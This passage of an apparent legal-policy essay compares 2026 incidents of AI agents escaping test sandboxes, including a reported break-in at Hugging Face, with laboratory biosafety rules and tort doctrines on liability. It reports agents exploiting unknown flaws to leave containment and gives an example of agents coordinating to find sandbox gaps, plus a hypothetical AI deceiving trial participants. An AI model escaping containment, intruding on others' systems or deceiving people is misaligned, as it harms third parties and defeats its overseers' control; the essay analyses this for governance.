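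Texas A&M had a Responsible Official and annual inspections, as the law required. But *Select Agents and Toxins*, an enforcement record kept by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), lists an allegation that the official had not ensured that staff corrected the problems the inspections found. The university also allegedly let untrained people handle listed agents and failed to investigate when three workers had raised antibody levels. The inspector general notes that parties to such settlements deny liability. However, the university's president, Elsa Murano, answered "Essentially, yes" when a reporter asked whether the university acknowledged the breaches, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*.

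Texas A&M agreed in February 2008 to pay a $1 million fine, when most earlier fines had been between about $12,000 and $50,000. The maximum was $500,000 for each violation, and the inspector general's office counted more than a dozen, so the university could have owed over $6 million. CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008) reports that Murano proposed a large fine to get the research restarted sooner. The suspended work made up 1% of the university's $570 million annual research spending, so the seven months of suspension before the settlement had held up about $3.3 million of research, more than three times the fine. The power to stop work was probably a stronger sanction than the power to fine.

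Edward Hammond, who had directed the Sunshine Project, doubted that a million dollars would deter other institutions and thought the publicity had hurt more. That publicity depended on Texas A&M being a public university. A private AI company does not have to answer freedom-of-information requests, so someone in Hammond's position would have to rely on leaks or the company's own disclosures.

The Texas A&M case is further evidence that laboratory rules fail too. CIDRAP's *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* mentions two other accidents from the same summer, the escape at Pirbright and an anthrax spill in Mississippi. Penalties may even discourage people from reporting accidents. When the HHS OIG later reviewed 21 registered laboratories and similar institutions, half of them cited fear of negative consequences as an obstacle to reporting. The review found no evidence that any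 of the 21 was under-reporting, which is mildly reassuring, although accidents that a laboratory never recorded are hard to find.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research makes a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread, usually to prepare for future outbreaks. It is the closest biological equivalent to improving a model's hacking ability, or removing its refusals, to test what it can do.

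In the United States, a policy imposing stricter oversight of such research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The White House order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), called for the suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, but they took more than 14 months.

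The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) finally appeared on 20 July 2026. It is a policy made under the 2025 executive order, although the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026) calls it an executive order. The policy bans federal funding for research that makes a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the results could seriously harm society. An independent body must review borderline proposals. Researchers who discover that their work may fall under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

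An institution that breaks the policy can lose its funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The same penalty can apply to a failure "to recognize and report" dangerous research that nobody had planned. On the scale of four states of knowledge, the penalty therefore covers both institutions that knew and those that ought to have found out. Institutions must also certify that they comply, and a false certificate could lead to a claim for defrauding the government.

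The policy is not yet fully in operation. Funding agencies had until 17 November to issue detailed guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The suspension ordered in 2025 continues until the agencies issue their guidance and the new review system exists.

The policy also has large gaps. It only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, and according to the policy, a complete ban would need new legislation. It mostly leaves purely computational research alone, including the design of new organisms, unless someone plans to make them. A private company that used its own money to enhance an unlisted virus would therefore face few of the rules that bind a university. That company is a fairer comparison for an AI developer than a government laboratory licensed to keep anthrax.

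### What binds an AI developer

AI developers wrote most of the early rules themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, introduced "AI Safety Levels" modelled loosely on biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds called High and Critical, and Google DeepMind has a similar document.

Anthropic borrowed only part of the idea of biosafety levels, which mainly set rules for the room where people handle the microbe. Anthropic's own levels, as first applied, were mainly meant to stop outsiders from stealing a model and users from misusing it. The company gave much less attention to keeping a model inside a test environment, which is where its safeguards failed in 2026.

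A more serious weakness is that companies can change their own rules. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, whereas a laboratory could not stop containing anthrax because a rival was careless.

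California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives these promises some legal weight. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the framework must cover risks from models that they use only internally. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. But developers decide most of what their frameworks contain, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little.

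Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

However, the Act exempts research, testing and development carried out before a model goes on the market. The exemption is easier to apply to the research model that OpenAI never planned to release than to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That limit seems to be meant for deliberate trials, though a test that ends up on Hugging Face's servers has arguably become a real-world test. The Commission, which reportedly plans to investigate both OpenAI and Anthropic, may have to settle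 the question.

### Why the Hugging Face intrusion went unreported to any state

Probably no state law required OpenAI to report the intrusion. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, but according to KQED, this covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. Roughly, the law treats a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Its chief executive reportedly asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to help pay for better defences, which is a tenth of the damage threshold.

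The law also requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, even if no one is injured, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law exempts evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour, and KQED reads it as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading may be too generous to OpenAI, because ExploitGym was designed to make models exploit software flaws, not to make them deceive OpenAI. California would still have to prove that the agents had deceived the company, which would be difficult if they had only gone unnoticed.

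New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027. The biosecurity newsletter mattsbiodefense concluded in *Five Things* (2026) that the intrusion "probably" triggered no duty under SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. It added that the original RAISE bill would have required a report, but Governor Kathy Hochul had that part removed. That part covered incidents in which a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested, if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm.

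The state laws therefore require a report after harm, or something close to it, while the rules for listed pathogens require one after a failure of containment. This matters because the early failures are the ones that give a warning. One example is the alert of 27 June, which came after OpenAI's agents had taken control of a shared internal service. A laboratory would have had to report immediately if a listed pathogen had escaped from the safety cabinet into the rest of the building. The table shows when various reports would have been due if their deadlines had run from that alert. The European deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches and comes from a code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

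| Rule | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US rules for listed pathogens | Immediate | 27 June |
| US gain-of-function policy of 2026 | 24 hours | 28 June |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 30 June |
| European code of practice | 5 days | 2 July |
| SB 53 | 15 days | 12 July |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Even if SB 53 had covered the June alert, its fifteen-day deadline would have allowed OpenAI to report the alert in the middle of the attack. That deadline is reasonable for a report describing an accident that is over, but it is too long if the report is meant to help prevent the next one.

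An earlier report would have helped only if someone had the power to act on it. The CDC stopped Texas A&M's research, but SB 53 does not give California's emergency services office the power to suspend a test. US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would create duties to report incidents and preserve technical records, and a power to order a shutdown.

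### How written rules help to prove negligence

In many American states, breaking a safety law without a good excuse is negligence in itself if the law was meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man died when a car hit the buggy he was driving at night without lights. New York's highest court held that driving without the lights the law required was negligence, and that the jury could not excuse it. The negligence affected the claim only if the missing lights had contributed to the collision.

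The effect of breaking a safety law on a negligence claim varies by jurisdiction. California presumes that someone who breaks such a law was negligent but lets them rebut the presumption. New York courts usually treat breach of a regulation, as opposed to a statute, only as evidence of negligence. In Great Britain, breach of health and safety regulations has generally been no more than evidence of negligence since 2013.

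If a federal statute had required independent monitoring of every hacking test that ran without the usual filters, Hugging Face could have relied on OpenAI's failure to use its monitoring software, without expert testimony on the cost of monitoring or how likely an escape had seemed. Hugging Face would still have had to show that monitoring would probably have prevented the intrusion.

SB 53 is a poor substitute for such a rule. Even if OpenAI had broken its published framework, a court might decide that California passed the law to prevent catastrophes, not to protect one company from another's escaped agents. A developer's failure to report is also unlikely to help a claimant if the report would have come after the harm.

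Most claimants will therefore have to establish the standard of care with other evidence, such as the developer's promises, its precautions on other projects, competitors' practices and expert opinion. OpenAI's framework could be part of that evidence. The mattsbiodefense newsletter argues that the framework "strongly implies" that an event like the July intrusion should halt further development of such models. OpenAI could reply that the framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, so an escape matters only as evidence of what it can do.

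American courts usually let a jury consider a company's internal rules but do not treat them as the legal standard. Otherwise a company that set itself demanding rules would be easier to sue than one that wrote nothing down. The approach is sensible, but it means much depends on the skill of each side's experts, and it leaves developers uncertain about what they have to do. A clear rule would help careful developers as well as claimants, although obeying it would not be a complete defence if the circumstances plainly called for more precautions.

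### Where AI models differ from pathogens

The comparison is strongest on who bears the risk. McGill University's *OpenAI safety test exposes gaps in AI governance* (2026) reports that Simon Blanchette, a lecturer in the university's management faculty, argues that safety tests can transfer risk to third parties who never agreed to take part. Janet Parker and the residents of Lanzhou had not agreed to the risk they bore either. Models and pathogens differ in other respects, and the differences do not all favour the same side.

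Microbiologists have long sorted pathogens by how dangerous they are, and a frozen stock of *Brucella* does not become more dangerous from one year to the next. AI developers have no agreed scale, and they may discover how dangerous a model is only by running a test that itself requires containment. This weakens the case against a developer, because the developer can argue that nobody could have known which precautions were necessary.

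But laboratories also classify unfamiliar microbes. A biosafety chart from North Dakota State University assigns close relatives of a level 4 microbe to level 4 until there is enough data to reclassify them. A developer could similarly assume that a new model is at least as dangerous as its predecessor. The difference between biology and AI is also narrowing, because the 2026 gain-of-function policy relies on case-by-case judgments of risk instead of a list of pathogens.

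A laboratory can check its physical containment with a gauge that shows whether air is flowing in, but no instrument can show that a piece of software has no undiscovered flaws. A developer deserves some allowance for this. However, it can disconnect the test machines from every other network and copy in the software they need beforehand, which costs far less than building a biosafety level 4 laboratory. Like a laboratory with one unfiltered duct, OpenAI's sandbox was not sealed, because it was connected to a service for downloading software.

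Unlike a virus, which escapes by chance, an AI agent can search for a gap in its containment. As an invented example, suppose a sandbox has 1,000 possible weak points, one of which is open, and each agent has time to try one. A single agent choosing at random has a 0.1% chance of getting out. If 700 agents choose at random, there is about a 50% chance that at least one succeeds. If they use a message board to avoid trying the same points, the chance rises to 70%. This is why communication between agents should have worried OpenAI.

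In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), young offenders had escaped from an island camp, allegedly while the officers in charge of them were asleep, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the officers, who were there to prevent such an escape, could owe the yacht's owners a duty of care. It rejected the argument that the boys' own decisions were an intervening act, which broke the link between the officers' carelessness and the harm. A developer might make a similar argument about its agents' own plan, but the argument ought to be weaker still for an AI system, which the law does not treat as a person.

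The security rules for listed pathogens are also a model for containing AI systems that can plan, because they are meant to stop thieves, who plan too. Laboratories must keep the most dangerous pathogens behind at least three security barriers and monitor one of the barriers for attempts to get around it. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, unless the barriers can delay an intruder for longer than that. In July, by contrast, OpenAI took 11 days just to notice that its AI agents were online.

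Harm from an AI agent can spread faster than harm from a laboratory accident. A laboratory accident often begins with one infected person, who may not feel ill for days. KQED reports that the attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. A developer can also start hundreds of copies of an agent at once, all with the same weaknesses. The developer's duty is stronger because people may not have time to investigate before the damage is done. A careful developer therefore needs monitoring that can stop a test automatically.

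An escaped AI agent usually depends on a model that is still running on the developer's computers, so the developer can stop it by shutting the model down. This is a strong reason to expect more of a developer than of a virologist, who cannot switch off an escaped virus. A working off switch is a small burden compared with the harm it can prevent, and failing to use it after a warning is a separate fault from letting the agent out. Blanchette warns that the developer must first notice the escape.

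Shutting down a model does not undo all the harm it has caused. Stolen passwords remain usable until somebody replaces them, and malicious software that an agent has published may keep spreading. If an agent copied the model to outside computers, the developer would no longer be able to shut down every copy. Isolation therefore has to come first, even for a developer that can reliably shut down the model on its own computers.

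Dangerous research can also prevent harm. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would prefer investment in safe facilities to a ban on research that might help to detect and treat disease. In the Washington Examiner article, the political consultant Joe Borelli likens AI development to gain-of-function research but does not call for a ban either. He wants mandatory incident reports and perhaps limits on the pace of development.

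A developer can make Segal's argument for testing a model's hacking ability, and a court should take it seriously when deciding whether running the test was reasonable at all. But the argument does not excuse poor containment, since OpenAI could have isolated and monitored its test and still learned nearly as much from it.

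## Strict liability for dangerous things that escape

A developer that took reasonable care should win a negligence case, however much damage its AI agents did, but it would lose under strict liability. Since the 1860s, English courts have applied a form of strict liability to dangerous things that escape. American courts apply another form to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when done with care. Both rules have limits that would probably defeat a claim over an escaped AI agent by a company in Hugging Face's position. Strict liability also adds least where a developer knew a safeguard was missing, because negligence law already covers most of those cases.

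### The reservoir and the mine

In 1860, contractors building a reservoir to supply John Rylands's cotton mill found five old mine shafts in the reservoir bed. The shafts looked blocked, but they were poorly filled and joined passages leading to a nearby coal mine run by Thomas Fletcher. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), water escaped into the mine in 1860 and again in 1861, after which Fletcher closed the mine.

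Fletcher won the resulting case, *Rylands v Fletcher*. Under the rule Mr Justice Blackburn stated in 1866, someone who brings onto his land, for his own purposes, a thing "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must pay for the damage that naturally follows if it does escape, even if he was not careless. The House of Lords upheld Blackburn's decision in 1868 and added that the use of the land must be "non-natural", which later judges took to mean out of the ordinary.

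Rylands had not been careless. He had left the work on his reservoir to an engineer and contractors, who should have checked the shafts, and people were not usually liable for the carelessness of independent contractors. Under strict liability, Fletcher could recover damages from Rylands anyway. A similar rule would let the victims of the break-ins by Anthropic's models recover damages from Anthropic without first proving whether Anthropic or its contractor Irregular was at fault for the open internet connection.

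The judges also had recent disasters in mind. The blog mentions two reservoir bursts, which killed 78 people in 1853 and 238 in 1864. Rylands's reservoir was small by comparison. A court deciding its first big AI case soon after a catastrophe might also favour a strict rule.

### Foreseeing the harm but not the mechanism

The rule is less strict than Blackburn's words suggest. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), a tannery had used a solvent to degrease pelts, and until 1976 its workers regularly spilled small amounts on the floor. The solvent soaked into the ground and travelled more than a mile to a borehole that supplied drinking water. The water company had to spend about £1 million on another source.

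The House of Lords held that the tannery did not have to pay. The rule covered storing large amounts of solvent, but a reasonable person running a tannery before 1976 would not have expected a few spills to pollute a public water supply. A defendant is liable only if they could have foreseen the kind of harm, though they need not have been able to foresee how it would happen.

This distinction would matter for an escaped AI agent. OpenAI's agents got out through previously unknown software flaws, and the UK Human Rights Blog suggests that OpenAI may not have been negligent if the weakness was not reasonably evident. Under *Cambridge Water* the unknown flaw would be no defence, because it was only the way the harm came about. The harm itself, a break-in to another company's computers, is an unsurprising result of testing how well models break into computers.

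But English courts have narrowed the rule in other ways. In *Read v J Lyons & Co* (1947), an explosion injured an inspector inside a munitions factory, and she lost because nothing had escaped from the factory. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords confined the rule to exceptional dangers and to claimants with an interest in the affected land. A judge might accept that an agent leaving a data centre through a cable has escaped from land. But a company whose passwords were stolen and code copied has not suffered damage to its land, and the rule does not cover personal injury.

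According to the blog, English judges are unlikely to stretch *Rylands* to cover AI, because claimants can usually sue for negligence. They might also sue for trespass to goods, which means interfering with someone's belongings. In 2026 the High Court held Saudi Arabia liable in trespass for putting spyware on a critic's phones. But that intrusion was deliberate, and no English court has yet applied trespass to an accidental intrusion of this kind.

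### The American test

American courts look at the activity instead of the land. Many follow section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. The defendant is then strictly liable for physical harm the activity causes.

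Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School thinks advanced AI should count as abnormally dangerous, or "ultrahazardous" in the older term. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, compares it with blasting, which is necessary for tunnels but may always throw debris somewhere unexpected. AI models are getting better at hacking, and their safeguards are imperfect, so some danger remains whatever the developer does. Porcaro would let a victim collect the full loss from either the company hosting a model or the company using it. Under strict liability, juries would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a new and technical field.

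Whether section 20 covers testing a model with its safeguards off depends on four things.

**Foreseeable and highly significant risk.** Since the disclosures of July 2026, any developer can foresee that a model might escape from a hacking test. The risk in a single run is small, but even a small chance of very serious harm can be a highly significant risk. A claimant would need evidence that an escape could cause such harm, and no escape has done so far.

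**Physical harm** means injury to people or damage to land or tangible property. Porcaro concedes that this requirement is an obstacle, because most intrusions cause financial loss or expose data, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. An agent that disabled a hospital's computers or a water plant's pumps could easily cause physical harm, and Porcaro thinks courts might stretch the rule more readily in such cases.

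**Danger despite reasonable care.** Testing a model with safeguards off is abnormally dangerous only if it is still highly dangerous when done carefully. The risk depends largely on which safeguards are off. If a developer has removed only the model's refusals and runs it on closely monitored machines with no outside connection, the remaining risk may be quite low. If the machines are connected to the internet and nobody is watching, the risk is high, but this doesn't show that careful testing is dangerous, because the developer is not taking reasonable care.

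**Common usage.** The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that training and deploying the most advanced models is clearly uncommon because it takes so much computing power. That is a reasonable reading, but the *Restatement*'s commentary treats power lines and gas mains as common even where one company runs them all, because they are everywhere in the community. A developer could say the same of AI. The claimant would do better to define the activity narrowly, as testing advanced models for hacking ability without their usual safeguards, which few companies do.

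### A tank car outside Chicago

The court decided *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990) on the requirement that an activity be dangerous even when done with care. In January 1979 the chemical manufacturer American Cyanamid sent 20,000 gallons of toxic, flammable acrylonitrile by rail from Louisiana to New Jersey. At a railway yard just south of Chicago, workers saw it pouring from the bottom of the tank car. About a quarter of the load leaked out, and the authorities evacuated nearby homes for several hours. The railway company that ran the yard had to pay roughly $981,000 for the clean-up, and sued the manufacturer.

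Judge Richard Posner, writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago, refused to apply strict liability. The chemical had leaked because somebody had failed to maintain or check the outlet, not because it had eaten through the car, and with proper care the danger of a spill was negligible. Posner thought strict liability was useful where care cannot make an activity safe, because it gives people a reason to move the activity, do less of it or give it up. Sending the chemical around every city was not practical, so he left the railway to try to prove negligence.

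*Indiana Harbor* poses a problem for Porcaro's argument. Porcaro calls the OpenAI incident "a perfect example" because OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards. That lack of safeguards is better evidence of carelessness than of unavoidable danger, because OpenAI could have cut the machines off from the network and monitored the agents, as it did later.

A claimant could reply that an AI agent, unlike acrylonitrile, can search for weaknesses in its containment. This would be a good argument for strict liability if models kept escaping even when developers took every reasonable precaution. The escapes of 2026 do not yet show that. OpenAI had improved its containment before the escape on 20 September, but it still relied on an automatic shutdown that failed.

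In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo predicts that courts will not impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful. *Just Strict Liability*, a law review article, objects to this way of deciding because it lets judges subsidise an activity they favour by calling it ordinarily dangerous and applying the more lenient negligence rule. The objection is fair, but it would not help a claimant whose strict liability claim failed because care could have prevented the escape.

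### Weil and Ramakrishnan on how much to test

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) defends strict liability on economic grounds. It argues that AI developers create risks that other people bear, and that developers will do more to reduce those risks if they have to pay for the harm. Negligence law may require only established precautions, whereas strict liability would also give developers a reason to invent better ones.

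In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School prefers negligence, with some changes, to strict liability. Ramakrishnan points out that developers do not collect all the benefits of their models, so making them pay all the costs may discourage useful work. For example, a developer that has to pay whenever someone misuses an answer about safe doses of a common medicine will train the model to refuse too often. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unjustified.

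That argument is strong for released models but weaker for tests, because nobody benefits from a test machine having an unnecessary internet connection. A developer running its own test is also a user of the model rather than a seller. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to impose this kind of strict liability on sellers of dangerous items, as opposed to users.

The two also disagree about whether negligence law can deal with a developer that does too much of a dangerous activity. A driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier puts more pedestrians at risk, but no court would call that negligent if he drives carefully. In a manuscript from July 2026, Weil argues that AI development raises the same problem, because courts look for missing precautions and there may be no known precaution against some model behaviour. Ramakrishnan replies that carrying out the activity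 at all can be careless. Courts have held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to use.

Ramakrishnan is convincing about a single large decision, such as whether to release a model, but Weil has the better argument about how many tests to run. Suppose that, even with every reasonable precaution, each run has a one in 100,000 chance of an escape costing other people $20 million. The expected cost to them is then $200 per run. A strictly liable developer would cancel runs worth less than $200. Under negligence, it could carry out 10,000 of them for very little benefit, and a court would be unlikely to ask whether the last 9,000 were worthwhile.

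### Two changes to negligence law

Under current negligence law, a company that loses money through an AI system's misconduct may have no claim, because American courts recognise a duty to avoid causing purely economic loss only in limited circumstances. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care so that developers must take reasonable care to prevent their models from doing things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. For hacking, courts could borrow from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against it.

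The other change would let a claimant put the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless, provided the model had plainly malfunctioned. The jury could still decide for the developer. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care.

This would help in a case like Hugging Face's, since the developer holds most of the records. OpenAI might object that its agents had not malfunctioned because they were supposed to be hacking, but nobody had told them to hack Hugging Face. With both changes, a claimant would get much of the practical benefit of strict liability, and a careful developer would still have a defence. Product liability law would not achieve this, even if courts treat AI models as products, because it covers only products that someone sells or distributes. As Ramakrishnan points out, a model that escapes from an internal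 test has been neither sold nor distributed.

### Losses larger than the company

Neither rule works well when the harm would be more than the developer could pay, but Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better. A company that would go bankrupt whether it caused $1 trillion or $5 trillion of damage has no financial reason under strict liability to prefer the smaller disaster. Under negligence, extra precautions may persuade a jury not to hold the company liable. Its lawyers can also tell managers that following the best safety practices offers some protection from ruin, which would not be true under strict liability.

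Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets, could cause $200 billion of damage and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Ramakrishnan's figures. Since the developer cannot lose more than its assets, its expected cost is the price of the programme plus $5 billion multiplied by the probability of losing it.

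| Programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. On these figures, a negligence rule may not change that choice, although Ramakrishnan says it gives the developer a significant incentive to do more. The comprehensive programme costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected damage, so under Hand's formula even the advanced programme would be negligent. The developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, so it would still choose the basic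 programme, which costs it $60 million including the risk of bankruptcy.

Negligence does better only if juries are lenient. If a jury would always condemn the basic programme but had more than a 60% chance of excusing the advanced one, the advanced programme would become the cheapest choice. The comprehensive programme would never be the cheapest.

Weil's solution is to make developers pay for near misses, while they are still able to pay. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

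Those punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards much above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. At nine times compensation, the participants would share $90 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of what Weil's scheme requires. The scheme also requires estimating the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen, though Weil fairly replies that regulators have to make similar estimates with less information.

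Existing law also requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and Weil would drop that requirement. Ignoring a serious warning can already count as reckless, so a claimant may not need the change if the developer did that. The proposal therefore matters most when the developer was only careless, or not careless at all. Weil accepts that it would not work if catastrophes came without earlier near misses, but there have been many near misses in 2026.

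### The incentive not to know

The alert of 27 June counts against OpenAI, and it exists only because OpenAI had a monitoring tool. Since knowing about a risk can turn an accident into negligence, or negligence into recklessness, a cynical company might conclude that it is safer not to monitor.

Negligence law has a partial answer, because a company is also liable for failing to find out what it should have known. Suppose that checking a test environment costs $100,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a gap. The gap would cost $50,000 to close and, if left open, would have a 50% chance of causing $10 million of damage. Checking therefore costs $105,000 on average, including repairs, and prevents $500,000 of expected damage. A strictly liable developer would check. A developer liable only for negligence would also check if it expected to lose at least a quarter of the cases in which it had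 not checked, since not checking would then cost it at least $125,000 on average.

Strict liability is more reliable here because the victim does not have to prove that the developer should have looked for problems. But a developer that expects to find a problem it does not want to fix would still have a reason not to look. Ramakrishnan points out that evidence of bad conduct can still lead to punitive damages, and juries may also award more for pain and suffering.

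Strict liability can also make keeping records of harm more costly. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it did not know whose agents were responsible. Suppose an attack causes $20 million of damage, and good logs raise the chance of tracing it to the developer from 30% to 90%. Under strict liability, keeping logs adds $12 million to what the developer can expect to pay after an attack, even if it was careful. A careful developer has less to fear from logs under negligence, because they may help prove that it took care.

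The same problem affects a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Once they are public, it may be impossible to show which model a criminal used. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability could perversely encourage publishing, because a developer that publishes is less likely to face a successful claim. Under negligence, a jury might at least count the decision to publish against the developer.

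The best remedy is to require developers to look for harm and report it. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to discover or disclose the harm they cause, or that do not hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if their company had not hired such investigators. Ramakrishnan doubts that these penalties would be enough and wants regulators, or independent experts with legal powers, to check developers' work before anything goes wrong. In 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote that such rules might be premature, but now thinks that dangerous capabilities are emerging.

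### Research and insurance

Strict liability would also make some useful tests unprofitable. Suppose a hacking test costs $1 million and is worth $1.2 million to the developer. Its results are worth another $5 million to governments, security firms and other developers. Even with every reasonable precaution, the test causes $500,000 of expected damage to outsiders. Under negligence, the developer runs the test and gains $200,000. Under strict liability, it would lose $300,000, so it cancels a test that would have been worth a net $4.7 million to society.

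Weil's answer is to subsidise research that benefits other people. Ramakrishnan objects that a subsidy would have to reward particular uses of a model in particular circumstances, which would be very hard to administer. That objection holds when a model answers everyday questions about medicine, but a hacking test is a separate project with a budget, so a government that wanted the results could pay for it on condition that the developer isolated and monitored the model.

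Insurance could spread the cost of accidents that happen even when developers are careful. Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. A developer that could not find an affordable policy would have to either raise enough capital to cover the risk itself or not deploy the system. An insurer might also notice dangers that an optimistic developer had overlooked.

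It is unclear whether insurers could do this well. They usually base prices on past claims, and there have been few. Ramakrishnan adds that general-purpose models are hard to insure because people can misuse them in so many ways. Tests should be easier to insure than released models because the insurer can find out how many agents will run and what they can connect to. It can also require monitoring, as a fire insurer requires sprinklers. Potential victims need insurance too. After the OpenAI incident, the law firm Vorys advised checking for gaps in policies covering cyberattacks, professional liability and directors.

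The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to buy insurance but limits their liability, so the public bears the largest losses. Weil rejects this approach for AI, arguing that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. A liability limit would also recreate the bankruptcy problem for developers that could afford to pay more.

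### Legislation in Europe and the United States

The European Union applies strict liability to defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

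The claimant must show a defect but does not have to prove carelessness, so the UK Human Rights Blog calls the system "qualified strict liability". In most countries the company also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer that removed a safeguard or ignored a warning about it would have trouble using that defence.

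The directive would do little for a company like Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it. Even they cannot claim for damage to property or data they use purely for work. It is also doubtful whether the directive covers a model that has never left its developer's test environment. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 offers even less, because its definition of a product does not include software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the Act.

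Another European proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people and businesses sue for harm caused by AI more generally. It would still have required fault, but would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove that the fault had caused the harm. Those changes might have helped a victim more than strict liability for products would when the developer holds all the records. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after it failed to make progress.

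In the United States, a model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable, but only for catastrophes, which include 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. The Hugging Face intrusion was far too small to qualify. The bill would work best for disasters just above the threshold, because a large developer could pay for the damage, and worst for disasters that would bankrupt the developer.

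Members of Congress have proposed broader rules. Wu reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties bring claims against AI developers. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

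On that description, the SAFE AI Act fits the Hugging Face intrusion better than *Rylands*, section 20 or the European directive, because the victim was a third party and OpenAI had not intended the attack. If developers could defend themselves by proving reasonable care, the Act would resemble the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule. Otherwise, it would impose strict liability for escaped agents, and Congress should also require developers to keep logs and report incidents so that victims can find out whom to sue.

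## Automated cars: Uber in Tempe and Tesla in Key Largo

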